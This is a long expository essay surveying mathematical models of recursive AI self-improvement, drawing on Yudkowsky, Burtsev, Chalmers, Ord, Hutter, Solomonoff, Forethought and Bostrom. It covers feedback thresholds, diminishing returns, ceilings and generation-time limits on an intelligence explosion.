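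Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game as an example of how badly people combine their efforts. Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which substantially weakens the example.

Yudkowsky has no measurement that separates the effects of poor organisation from those of harder problems, and he says the sociology of science isn't his field. The distinction matters because AI researchers might avoid poor organisation, while harder problems would lower p for any researcher. He treats the fossil record as evidence about the difficulty of the task and the record of science as evidence about the scientists, and both readings favour a high return.

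### Curves that the past could refute

Yudkowsky knows that a list like this invites people to pick the precedent they prefer, so he asks modellers to state each position as a set of return curves, which give the output for any cumulative investment. The curves must be precise enough that their consequences can be calculated, and the modeller must also say which past observations would rule a curve out.

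If each equal step in intelligence required ten times as much hardware, and modern humans were two steps above *Australopithecus*, their brains would be a hundred times larger. The actual increase was far smaller, so the tenfold claim fails. But this refutation depends on how many steps separate the two species, and we have no unit of intelligence to count them with.

He would also count irregular curves as improbable, such as one on which progress stays manageable throughout human history and then becomes much harder just as AI starts to do research. Modellers would first formalise each position separately, then put all the curves into a common framework and tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes. In the most ambitious stage, they would give simpler curves a higher prior probability and update those probabilities on the historical record.

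Even then Yudkowsky expects only a few yes-or-no answers, and he fits no curve in the paper. He is confident that AI will "go FOOM", his phrase for a very fast intelligence explosion, because he thinks most of the regular curves that would prevent one are already inconsistent with history. He made this judgement informally. Nobody had done the calculation, and he thought early attempts at it would more probably produce the answer "Dunno".

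### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) states the threshold in a form that researchers could in principle measure. It defines capability x as the average logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, so equal steps in x are equal percentage savings. This supplies the missing unit, at least for research ability.

When x rises slightly, better AI makes further research more productive. The recursive gain, a, is the size of this effect per unit of x if nothing gets in its way. Only a fraction χ of it survives testing, training and deployment to benefit the next system. At the same time, research gets harder, which lowers its productivity by σ per unit of x. The reproduction number compares the two effects:

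R = χa/σ

One of his scenarios starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. A rise of 0.01 in x then adds 1.5% to research productivity through feedback and subtracts 2% because research gets harder, so R is 0.75. When x reaches 0.2, χ is 0.88 and σ is 2.5. The same rise now adds 2.6% and subtracts 2.5%, so R is 1.06.

To see why this ratio counts further gains, suppose a lucky discovery puts a developer slightly ahead of its expected path, and let v be the speed at which x is rising. Each unit of the lead produces new gains at a rate of vχa, while harder research erodes it at a rate of vσ. A unit therefore lasts 1/(vσ) on average and produces χa/σ further units in that time. Improvements, unlike neutrons, are not used up, but the count still works because rising difficulty erodes the lead instead.

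If feedback is immediate and χa and σ are constant, Burtsev's equation becomes the power law for A = e^x, with p = 1 + χa − σ. In that case, R is greater than 1 exactly when p is greater than 1.

### Fast progress below 1 and slow progress above it

The speed v cancels out of R. More money and staff can make research faster, but the lead then grows and wears away faster in the same proportion. In Burtsev's model, getting halfway to the limit of the current research paradigm takes 24 years without any feedback. Multiplying baseline research productivity by ten cuts this to 2.4 years, but R stays at zero.

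Feedback below the threshold also speeds up progress. In his "smooth scaling" scenario, R never exceeds 0.18, but progress reaches the halfway point in 21.4 years and the 80% point in 74 years instead of 96.

Progress above the threshold can be much slower than progress with the tenfold increase in effort. In the scenario that starts at R = 0.75, R stays above 1 for only about five years and peaks at 1.06. The equations imply that the speed of progress changes by just a few percent during those years. Even if the growth rate at the peak continued, a small lead would take more than a century to double. The scenario reaches the halfway point after 12.9 years, over five times as long as in the scenario with ten times the baseline productivity and no feedback. Judging by speed alone would therefore misidentify which system is self-amplifying.

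When R is well above 1, the delay between making an improvement and getting better research from it also limits growth. A small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per delay, however large the research effort. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the lead can double at most once every six months.

In these scenarios, Burtsev assumes a finite research frontier, near which σ rises without bound and R falls towards zero. A new architecture could move the frontier outwards and raise R again. He chose a, σ and the path of χ for illustration and says no direct estimates constrain them, so the dates follow from his assumptions and are not forecasts.

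### One number for many returns

A single value of m or R describes the loop at one level of capability, but Yudkowsky expects the return to change with the level. He repeats a prediction from 2008 that a self-improving mind will either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth. He also thinks that adding enough hardware could move a system from below 1 to above 1, because each improvement in its algorithms would then apply to more computing power.

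The order of high and low returns can matter more than their average. Suppose the first gain is one unit, and the multiplier is 1.5 for the next ten rounds and 0.5 for the ten after that. The gains add up to about 229 units. If the low multiplier comes first, they add up to 2.2. The average multiplier and the final gain are the same in both cases.

Returns can also differ between kinds of work. Suppose that research requires ten tasks that cost the same at first, and that AI makes eight of them ten times cheaper while the other two stay the same. If Burtsev's x weights the tasks equally, it rises by 1.84, as it would if every task had become 6.3 times cheaper. But a research project that needs all ten tasks becomes only 3.6 times cheaper, and the two unchanged tasks now make up 71% of its cost. Another tenfold saving on the other eight would raise x by 1.84 again but cut the project's remaining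 cost by only 26%. The feedback per unit of x would fall from 0.69 to 0.16. If σ stayed the same, R measured over the first improvement would be more than four times the return on the second.

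## Gains that shrink to a bounded total

An AI that never stops improving may still end up only slightly better than it began, because an endless series of gains can have a finite total. The simplest case is a constant multiplier m. A first gain of g leads to gains of gm, gm², gm³ and so on. If m is below 1, they add up to

total gain = g/(1 − m)

If the first gain is g and each later gain is m times the one before, with m between 0 and 1, the gains after the first add up to m times the total. The total therefore equals g plus m times the total, which gives g/(1 − m). An AI whose gains are one unit, a half, a quarter and so on ends up two units above its starting point. With the same first gain, it would end up ten units above if m were 0.9 and a hundred if m were 0.99. At m = 1 the gains stop shrinking and the total has no bound.

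### Halving gains

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains compound as 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ..., which approaches a ceiling about 21.4% above the starting level. The first four generations produce a total gain of about 19.9%.

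Halving is only an example. If the first gain is still 10% and each later percentage gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, the ceiling is very sensitive to that fraction.

| Each percentage gain as a fraction of the last | Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 2.65 |
| 0.99 | about 17,300 |
| 1 | none |

In the third row, capability passes 100 times its starting level in the 65th generation, compared with the 49th under a constant 10% gain. Returns diminish in all of the first three rows, but only the first two would prevent superintelligence by Chalmers's hundredfold standard. He gives no evidence for any particular fraction. He suspects that returns would not diminish at all, because a 10% gain in relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%.

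### Shrinking gains without a ceiling

If the gain in generation n is 10/n percent, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. They shrink towards zero, as Chalmers's do, but their total has no bound. This is because the generations from the third onwards can be divided into an endless series of blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and every block adds more than 5 percentage points to the total. Generations 3 and 4 add 5.8 points, generations 5 to 8 add 6.3, and generations 9 to 16 add 6.6.

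Growth of this kind is so slow that capability takes about 620 generations to double and about 640,000 to quadruple. Capability has no ceiling in this case, but on any human timescale it appears to have one.

Gains that tend to zero lead to a ceiling only if they shrink fast enough. Ord shows that the total grows without limit if gains are proportional to 1/n, or even to 1/(n log n), which shrinks slightly faster. The total becomes bounded if n in the first formula, or log n in the second, is raised to any power above 1. The table shows how hard it would be to tell whether a process's gains shrink fast enough to create a ceiling.

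| Gain in generation n | After 4 | After 10 | After 1,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, halving each time | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10/n^1.1 percent | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 2.86 |
| 10/n percent | 1.22 | 1.33 | 2.10 | no limit |

After ten generations the second and third rows differ by less than 3%, and no AI developer has close to a thousand generations of data.

### Where the rate of progress reaches zero

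In continuous form, a ceiling needs f(A) to fall to zero, as it does in the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At A = K the bracket is zero and growth stops. The ceiling row in the table of outcomes uses this equation with k = 1/9 and K = 10. In that case, A grows fastest at 5, halfway to the ceiling, and takes 40 years to climb from 1 to 9. Close to the ceiling, the gap shrinks by about 10.5% a year, so each year's gain is about 0.895 times the last, as in a series with a constant multiplier below 1.

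A pure power law can't level off at a ceiling, because kA^p is positive at every level of A. Using one therefore assumes that no ceiling exists, so estimating p can't reveal one.

The assumption can badly mislead a forecaster. In the logistic example, the elasticity of progress with respect to capability is 0.89 at A = 1. A forecaster who measured it there and extrapolated with a power law would expect A to reach 10 after 26 years and 100 after 60, but A never reaches either value. Someone who kept measuring would get some warning, since the elasticity falls to 0.75 at A = 2 and to zero at A = 5. But a falling elasticity does not prove there is a ceiling, because it might level off at a value that allows slow growth to continue.

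### Burtsev's finite frontier

A feedback loop can amplify strongly for a while and still run into a ceiling. Burtsev models this by multiplying research productivity by

(1 − x/X)^β

where x is research capability, X is the frontier of the current research paradigm, and β determines how sharply research gets harder on the way there. From this factor he derives the rate of hardening, σ = β/(X − x). With X = 1 and β = 2, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 200 when 99% of the distance is behind. As long as the feedback χa stays bounded, the reproduction number R = χa/σ must therefore fall towards zero.

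Burtsev's most extreme scenario sets the recursive gain a at 15, five times its value in the scenario where R peaked at 1.06. R starts at 3.75, rises to about 5.3 before the frontier begins to dominate, and drops below 1 when x reaches 0.87, by which time most of the progress is over. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. In this scenario the system goes from one to the other in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback.

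The ceiling is the same in both cases because feedback in this model affects only how soon the system gets near it. As x approaches 1, feedback in the fast scenario makes research more than a million times as productive, but the factor (1 − x)² still brings progress to a halt.

X is the limit of one research paradigm, and a new paradigm could raise it. At x = 0.9 in the fast scenario, R has fallen to 0.75. If a new architecture then raised X from 1 to 2, R would immediately rise to 8.2. Progress could therefore come in several bursts, each ending when researchers exhaust one paradigm. Because Burtsev sets X to 1, the model doesn't specify how large a real improvement the whole distance to X represents.

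### How far away the ceilings are

Ord lists several places where an intelligence explosion might level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Nobody knows how far above present systems this limit is, and the gap surely differs between activities.

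Of the possible ceilings, the physical limits on what a given amount of matter and energy can compute are the easiest to estimate, and they are very far from being reached. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the higher rate would take about 0.03 watts at Landauer's limit. A brain uses about 20 watts, and today's AI chips use far more for the same rate.

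More energy would raise this ceiling further, but only slowly beyond a certain point. Ord notes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expanding to the others would take a very long time. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if humans, whom evolution produced only recently, were already near an upper limit.

The type of hardware and the type of algorithm may impose lower ceilings. An optimal silicon chip might still fall far short of what physics allows, and an optimal neural network might fall far short of the best algorithm that could run on the same chip. Nobody has measured either distance. Chips and networks are still improving, so both ceilings are above current systems, but this improvement doesn't show how far above. Either ceiling could change if developers switched to a different type of hardware or algorithm.

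Data could impose a ceiling much closer to present systems, at least for some skills. Ord points out that training data contains little of what people know but can't easily put into words, or of the context in which they work. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Performance may level off on tasks without such checks. A system could then have much room to improve at programming but almost none at choosing worthwhile research questions. If the feedback loop needs both skills, the weaker one could limit it.

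The starting system may be unable to improve itself very far. Ord gives the example of an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The agent might make some progress, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same. Its ceiling could be barely above its present level. Chalmers considers a similar worry, that small improvements might lead to a design that no further small change can improve. He replies that designers can also switch to a quite different design when they can see that it is better.

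The loop stops at the lowest of these ceilings, so the physical limits alone don't determine how far it can go. Researchers know least about the lower ceilings, but those are also the ones a change of method could raise. If limits on power and bandwidth cap only the speed of progress, capability can keep rising without bound.

### Hutter's maximum intelligence

Hutter looks for a ceiling that no change of method could raise. He starts from a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over these environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems could only approach its score.

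Hutter uses games as examples. In a world containing only tic-tac-toe, perfect play would be easy to learn, and faster computers would make nobody more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but the search is far too large to carry out. Suppose the best chess program has intelligence I = t at time t, so it reaches the maximum of 1 at t = 1. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same progress goes to infinity at t = 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly more intelligent.

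The finite maximum is partly a matter of definition, since an average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. Jafari and colleagues build a similar ceiling into their measure of capability. They divide a system's errors on a set of benchmarks by the lowest errors possible, and measure capability as the fall in the logarithm of that ratio. If errors are now 20 times the minimum on every benchmark, capability can rise by at most ln 20, or about 3.0 units. Their main theorems concern when capability becomes infinite, which cannot happen under this measure.

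The existence of an optimal agent is a more substantial claim, because no change of scale would let another agent beat it on average. But it doesn't tell us how far other agents are from the optimum. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to optimal, though he can't rule it out. He also suggests that among agents near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide which one survives or gains power. A ceiling of this kind doesn't rule out an explosion before it is reached.

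### Mahoney's bound on information

The programmer Matt Mahoney looked for a limit on how much information a program could gain by improving itself. In 2008 he posted a draft paper on self-improving programs to the SL4 mailing list. Denis (2008) replied in *A model of RSI* that there is no real difference between a program's code and its data, so "rewriting itself" does not describe anything special. Mahoney accepted this objection and suggested a different test, that a self-improving program takes in no new information from outside after it starts.

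Suppose that program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no outside input and no random choices. This limits how fast the programs' Kolmogorov complexity can grow. A program's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. Anyone who has P₁ can reconstruct Pₙ by running the process and stopping at the nth program. The only extra information needed is n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits, and a short set of instructions. After a million generations, the program can therefore contain only about 20 bits more than P₁ and those instructions, which is less than three letters of ordinary text.

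This is not strictly a ceiling, because log₂ n grows without limit, though only as slowly as the sum of gains proportional to 1/n. More importantly, complexity is a poor measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity and Intelligence* that random noise has the highest complexity of all. He also compares a single self-replicating strand of RNA with the planetary ecology that might descend from it. The ecology may in some sense be implicit in the strand, but the ecology can do far more in a given time.

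Chess is another example. A program that plays perfectly by searching to the end of the game has a short description, so the obstacle to using it is running time rather than a lack of information. A reply in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, on the forum LessWrong, applies this to self-improvement. A machine may be able to build only machines that it could already simulate, but the new machine could run much faster than the simulation. Mahoney's condition does not limit such gains in speed.

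A program's complexity limits what it can learn. For every program that predicts sequences, there is some sequence, not much more complex than the program itself, that it never learns to predict. A program cut off from outside information could hardly escape this limit by rewriting itself. But AI developers train their systems on data and run experiments, and Mahoney excluded machine learning from his definition for this kind of reason. Even in a closed loop, information can keep arriving, because a laboratory that runs the same number of experiments every month still gets new results.

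### An explosion below the ceiling

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that some ceiling exists. How much it matters depends on its height. Take the blow-up rule from the table of outcomes and add a ceiling at K:

dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/K)

With K = 10, a system that starts at A = 1 grows by 9% a year at first. Its growth rate rises to 25% a year at A = 5 and then falls, and the system takes about 13 years to reach A = 9, which is too slow to call an explosion. With K = 1,000, the system takes nine years to climb from 1 to 10, but only 13 more months to reach 990.

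Ord defends blow-up models on these grounds. An argument against an explosion therefore has to show that the ceiling is low, and neither Hutter's maximum nor the physical limits establish this. Chalmers adds that even a limited gain in intelligence could have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

A ceiling affects what to expect after an explosion. The explosion might level off far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord criticises discussions that assume it would stop only at those limits and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Explosions that start from different systems, or with different data, might also end at different levels.

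## How the length of a generation decides whether growth can blow up

As the yearly version of the blow-up rule showed, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date if every generation takes the same time, even without a ceiling. Larger gains don't change this. Consider the rule

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

The smooth equation dA/dt = A² goes from A = 1 to infinity in one unit of time. The stepwise version, in which each generation adds A², also starts at 1, and then gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After that the number of digits roughly doubles in each generation, and A₁₀ has 209 of them, but A is finite on every date. A also stays finite if each generation adds e^A instead, starting from A = 0, although A₄ is about 3 × 10¹⁹ and A₅ has more than 10 billion billion digits.

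The doubling time can fall towards zero whether or not growth blows up. If each generation of the A² rule takes a year, growth never blows up, but the average doubling time is 12 months in the first generation, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months, and it keeps falling towards zero. It also falls to zero in the power-law models with p above 1, which do blow up. Ord concludes that a doubling time falling towards zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but that only the generation time can show whether a blow-up is possible.

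### Fitting infinitely many generations into a finite time

Generations, with lengths T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, can get shorter as AI improves. Ord proves that A blows up exactly when these lengths add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many generations finish in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition.

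If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above its starting level plus that total. Now suppose the generation times have a finite total, t∞, but the gains do not. Then finitely many gains are enough to take A past any given level, and the generations that produce them finish before t∞, so A passes every level before t∞.

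A blows up in finite time only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains in A do not, and easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, generation n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2,048 after three generations, and after four, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the times 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have no finite total, so A never blows up. In his other example, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains have no finite total, so A blows up. But after 64 years A has gained only about 100 units and a generation already lasts less than 10⁻³⁶ seconds, so any real process would have departed from the formula long before then.

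A blow-up requires the slope of the curve to become infinite. Ord points out that a slope can increase through a larger rise or a shorter run. The two are indistinguishable in smooth equations, but when each generation takes time, a blow-up depends almost entirely on shortening the run, which is the length of a generation. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, adding one unit to A each time is enough for a blow-up.

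### Computers that speed up their own designers

Faster computers can shorten the generations that follow. In an example Ord credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they design, like the engineers in Yudkowsky's calculation. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years and speed doubles without end, so both conditions hold. But for the 21st doubling, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in about a minute.

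Yudkowsky had posted a version with the same numbers to a mailing list. In that version, computing power goes to infinity four years after AI researchers reach human level. Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that the doublings needed a more detailed argument.

The original model has different numbers and no separate generations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only humans do the research. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human community. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

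dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = (ln 2 / 4)c

Spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Once the artificial researchers match the human ones, c is 2 and the price of computing halves every two years instead of every four.

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.51. He regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. The equations leave out the time needed to build a factory, so in them computing gets cheaper as soon as the research is done.

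Generation times don't have to halve each time for growth to blow up. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of design work and the first takes two years. If the nth machine is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on. The first million generations take about 29 years, but the total time grows without limit, so growth doesn't blow up at any finite date. If the nth machine is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years, and growth blows up.

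Moravec had found the same contrast in 1999 with a smooth equation. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, which could happen if knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, there is a blow-up. By 2003 Moravec had narrowed the gap with his series of logarithms. Restated for generations, as Ord does, his threshold is that the nth machine must outpace the first by a factor that grows faster than

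n × log n × log(log n) × ...

This is only slightly stricter than requiring growth in proportion to n. At the millionth generation, n log n is about 14 million, while n² is a trillion.

The threshold assumes that each generation takes the same amount of work, which has not been true of computer chips. If the nth generation takes n times as much work as the first, machines that are n² times as fast are no longer enough for growth to blow up, because the generation times again shrink only as 1/n.

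### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop can get arbitrarily short, because some minimum time has to pass before an improvement is made. Suppose instead that there is no minimum. The first generation takes six months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and each raises capability by 50%. The generation times add up to 6/0.1 = 60 months and the gains have no limit, so capability blows up at month 60.

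Now suppose no generation can take less than a month. Generation length falls to this minimum after about 17 generations, at month 50, when capability is about 985 times its starting level. From then on, capability grows by 50% a month, which is exponential growth. The table gives capability as a multiple of the starting level.

| Month | No floor | One-month floor | Six months throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
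| 30 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 985 | 985 | 25.6 |
| 55 | 11,200 | 7,480 | 38.4 |
| 59 | 4.9 million | 37,900 | 38.4 |
| 60 | no value | 56,800 | 57.7 |
| 72 | no value | 7.4 million | 130 |

Until month 50, you can't tell from the curve whether there is a floor. After that, the doubling time stays at 1.7 months, down from 10.3 months in the first generation.

With a lower floor, the acceleration lasts longer and capability rises much further. A three-month floor would end the acceleration at month 31, with capability at 17 times its starting level, while a half-month floor would end it at month 55, at about 17,000 times.

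Ord expects growth during an explosion to be exponential at human speed, then super-exponential while AI shortens the generations, then exponential again at machine speed, and finally to level off near a ceiling. The middle two phases depend on each generation raising capability by the same percentage. If each generation added the same amount instead, growth would be linear once generations could get no shorter. If the percentage kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even then, but it would not blow up.

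Progress can still be fast and dangerous even if generations have a minimum length. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human-only progress every year.

### Delay as a speed limit

A modeller can also keep the equation smooth and put the generation time in as a delay, so that progress today depends on the capability of some time ago:

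dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Ord states that this equation also cannot blow up if the delay T is fixed. Progress during the next T units of time depends only on finite levels that A has already reached, so A is still finite at the end of that period and, by the same argument, at the end of every later one. A can blow up only if T shrinks to zero fast enough.

Burtsev's limit on amplification, a factor of R per delay, comes from an equation of this kind. In his model, a developer's lead wears away at a rate of vσ (the speed of progress times the rate at which research gets harder) and produces new gains at R times that rate. If the gains came back immediately, the lead would grow at a rate of vσ(R − 1), which rises without limit as research gets faster. With a delay of τ, the growth rate λ instead satisfies

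λ + vσ = vσR e^(−λτ)

For any R above 1, λ approaches but never reaches (ln R)/τ as v increases. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the lead's doubling time therefore approaches six months.

| vσ, per year | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 15.6 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 7.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6.1 months |

A developer already close to the limit gains almost nothing from speeding up research further. To double the limit, it would have to halve the delay or square R.

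Burtsev assumed the six-month delay as a plausible figure for his main scenarios. He used 0.3 years for closed laboratories with fast internal cycles and one year for improvements that spread between rival blocs. With R = 2, a lead could double no faster than every 3.6 months under the shorter delay and every 12 months under the longer one.

### How long real loops take

Ord's examples of loops range in length from seconds for a better scaffold, to months for a better way of training models, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks the loops similarly, with the shortest delays in software, where new models must be trained, and the longest in chip production, where factories must be built.

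Published figures for the software loop are rough. In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought put the training time of a leading model at about three months and the gap between one frontier model and the next at one to two years. The generation time is how long an improvement takes to go through research, training, testing and adoption before it helps anyone find the next improvement, so neither figure measures it directly.

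The gap between releases can also understate the length of a generation. A developer that starts a three-month training run every month can release a new model every month, but an improvement found today still takes at least three months to reach the researchers if it needs a full run. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and for later reinforcement learning.

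### Retraining from scratch

If every generation of AI needs a new model, training time seems to set a minimum length for each generation. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, examines whether this limit would hold. That depends on whether developers can use better software to shorten training.

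The note starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds one more doubling, because training must also take half as long. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power, and so in half the time. The whole cycle then takes half as long after six doublings, five for better models and one for faster training, so acceleration takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining. In the extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

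On this account, retraining puts no lower limit on the length of a generation. The cycle time keeps halving, so the generation times add up to a finite total and a blow-up remains possible. But ten halvings would cut a three-month run to about two hours. Forethought says the argument holds only if developers can split training across enough parallel chips, and warns that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. The argument is therefore persuasive for the first few halvings but gives little support for the later ones, which a blow-up also requires.

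Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models that begin when AI takes over all the research. In the version with retraining, half the computing power searches for better algorithms and half continually retrains the AI. These are the numbers of months until capability becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
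|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The slowdown is a factor of two to three and a half, far more than 20%. In the spreadsheets, full automation arrives suddenly while training runs are still long, and a model that has already trained for 100 days gains little from a few more weeks. The 20% estimate assumes that developers will have gradually shortened their runs before full automation arrives. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs get shorter beforehand or developers find large gains that need no retraining.

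The spreadsheet treats retraining as continuous, so it has no separate generations and every efficiency gain helps immediately. It can estimate how much retraining slows the approach to very high capability, but it can't test whether a minimum training time would stop the acceleration. The infinities in the table are therefore not evidence that growth would blow up despite such a minimum.

### Improvements between training runs

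Developers also improve models between training runs. They fine-tune them, change their prompts, give them better tools and make them cheaper to run, and Forethought treats such improvements as taking effect immediately. If enough progress came this way, the loop would be nearly continuous and the smooth equations would be a good guide. The note acknowledges that these gains could make an explosion very fast, but its growth models with retraining leave them out.

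A short loop can still fail the boundlessness condition. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months and improves its scaffold every day in between. The daily gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, as in Chalmers's halving example. Almost all of the 21% total arrives within a week, and the developer then waits for the next model. Gains from new models have no such limit, but each model still takes six months, so adding the daily loop raises capability on every date without causing a blow-up. Ord considers this pattern likely, because the shortest loops cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI better at research.

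Fine-tuning is a harder case because it changes the model itself. If an AI could keep learning through frequent small updates, with no limit on the total gain, those updates could replace full training runs. The minimum length of a generation would then be the time needed to make and test one update, which might be days or hours. Nobody has shown that such updates can replace full training indefinitely.

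The objection is much stronger for large finite gains than for a blow-up. The smooth equation dA/dt = A² takes A from 1 at t = 0 to 10 at t = 0.9 and to infinity at t = 1. If each generation lasts 0.01 units of time, A is 8.3 at t = 0.9 and about 30 at t = 1. If each lasts 0.1 units, A is 4.3 at t = 0.9 and 6.1 at t = 1. So if a smooth model of this form predicts a blow-up in five years, it approximates the first tenfold rise fairly well when a generation takes 18 days, but poorly when a generation takes six months.

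## Bostrom's equation: optimization power divided by recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the effort that goes into improving an AI from the difficulty of improving it. His fourth chapter asks how long a machine would take to climb from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it, and gives the speed of the climb as

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, which takes the place of A in the earlier equations. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If O is 100 units of effort a month and R is 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a month. Like the other smooth equations, Bostrom's leaves out the generation time.

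Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its three quantities, but he still concludes from it that a slow climb, though possible, is less likely than a moderate or fast one. A slow climb takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

### How hard each kind of mind is to improve

Recalcitrance can change as a system improves. Bostrom illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle, which starts out easy with the corners and edges, gets harder, and becomes easy again when few pieces are left.

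Bostrom expects high recalcitrance for biological enhancement. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns because most countries have already dealt with the worst deficiencies. Progress through drugs and genetic selection may get easier before it gets harder. Selective breeding would take many generations. Embryo testing would make selection much easier, but further gains would become difficult once parents had used the best existing gene variants. Children also take years to grow up, which counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by this route.

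Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a working copy of it as software. The first human emulation would be very hard to make and might need hundreds of scanning machines. Improving it would mostly mean changing software, so Bostrom expects recalcitrance to plummet at that point. It might rise again once the worst inefficiencies were gone and enough talented people had been scanned, or if governments restricted the copying of emulations.

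For other kinds of AI, Bostrom finds the recalcitrance of algorithms hard to predict. It could be extremely low if programmers lacked only one key insight, because finding it might take the system from below human level to far above it. Even if the algorithms were hard to improve, the system could still gain by reading what people have already written, and its developers could run it on more computers. He calls such unused resources overhangs. He imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

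Bostrom also expects optimization power to rise. People would invest more in a system that showed promise, and the system would later do more of the work of improving itself. Eventually its own effort would exceed that of its project and the rest of the world, a point he calls the crossover.

### Constant recalcitrance

In a box at the end of the argument, Bostrom solves the equation for two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance stays at a constant k, and the system does all the work on itself with an effort equal to its intelligence. Then

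dI/dt = I/k

and I = I₀e^(t/k), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69k.

Outside help changes the early part of this curve but not its eventual form. If people add a constant effort c, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)/k, and its solution is

I = (I₀ + c)e^(t/k) − c

While I is much smaller than c, intelligence rises at a nearly steady rate of c/k. Once I is much larger than c, intelligence doubles every 0.69k, as it would if c were zero.

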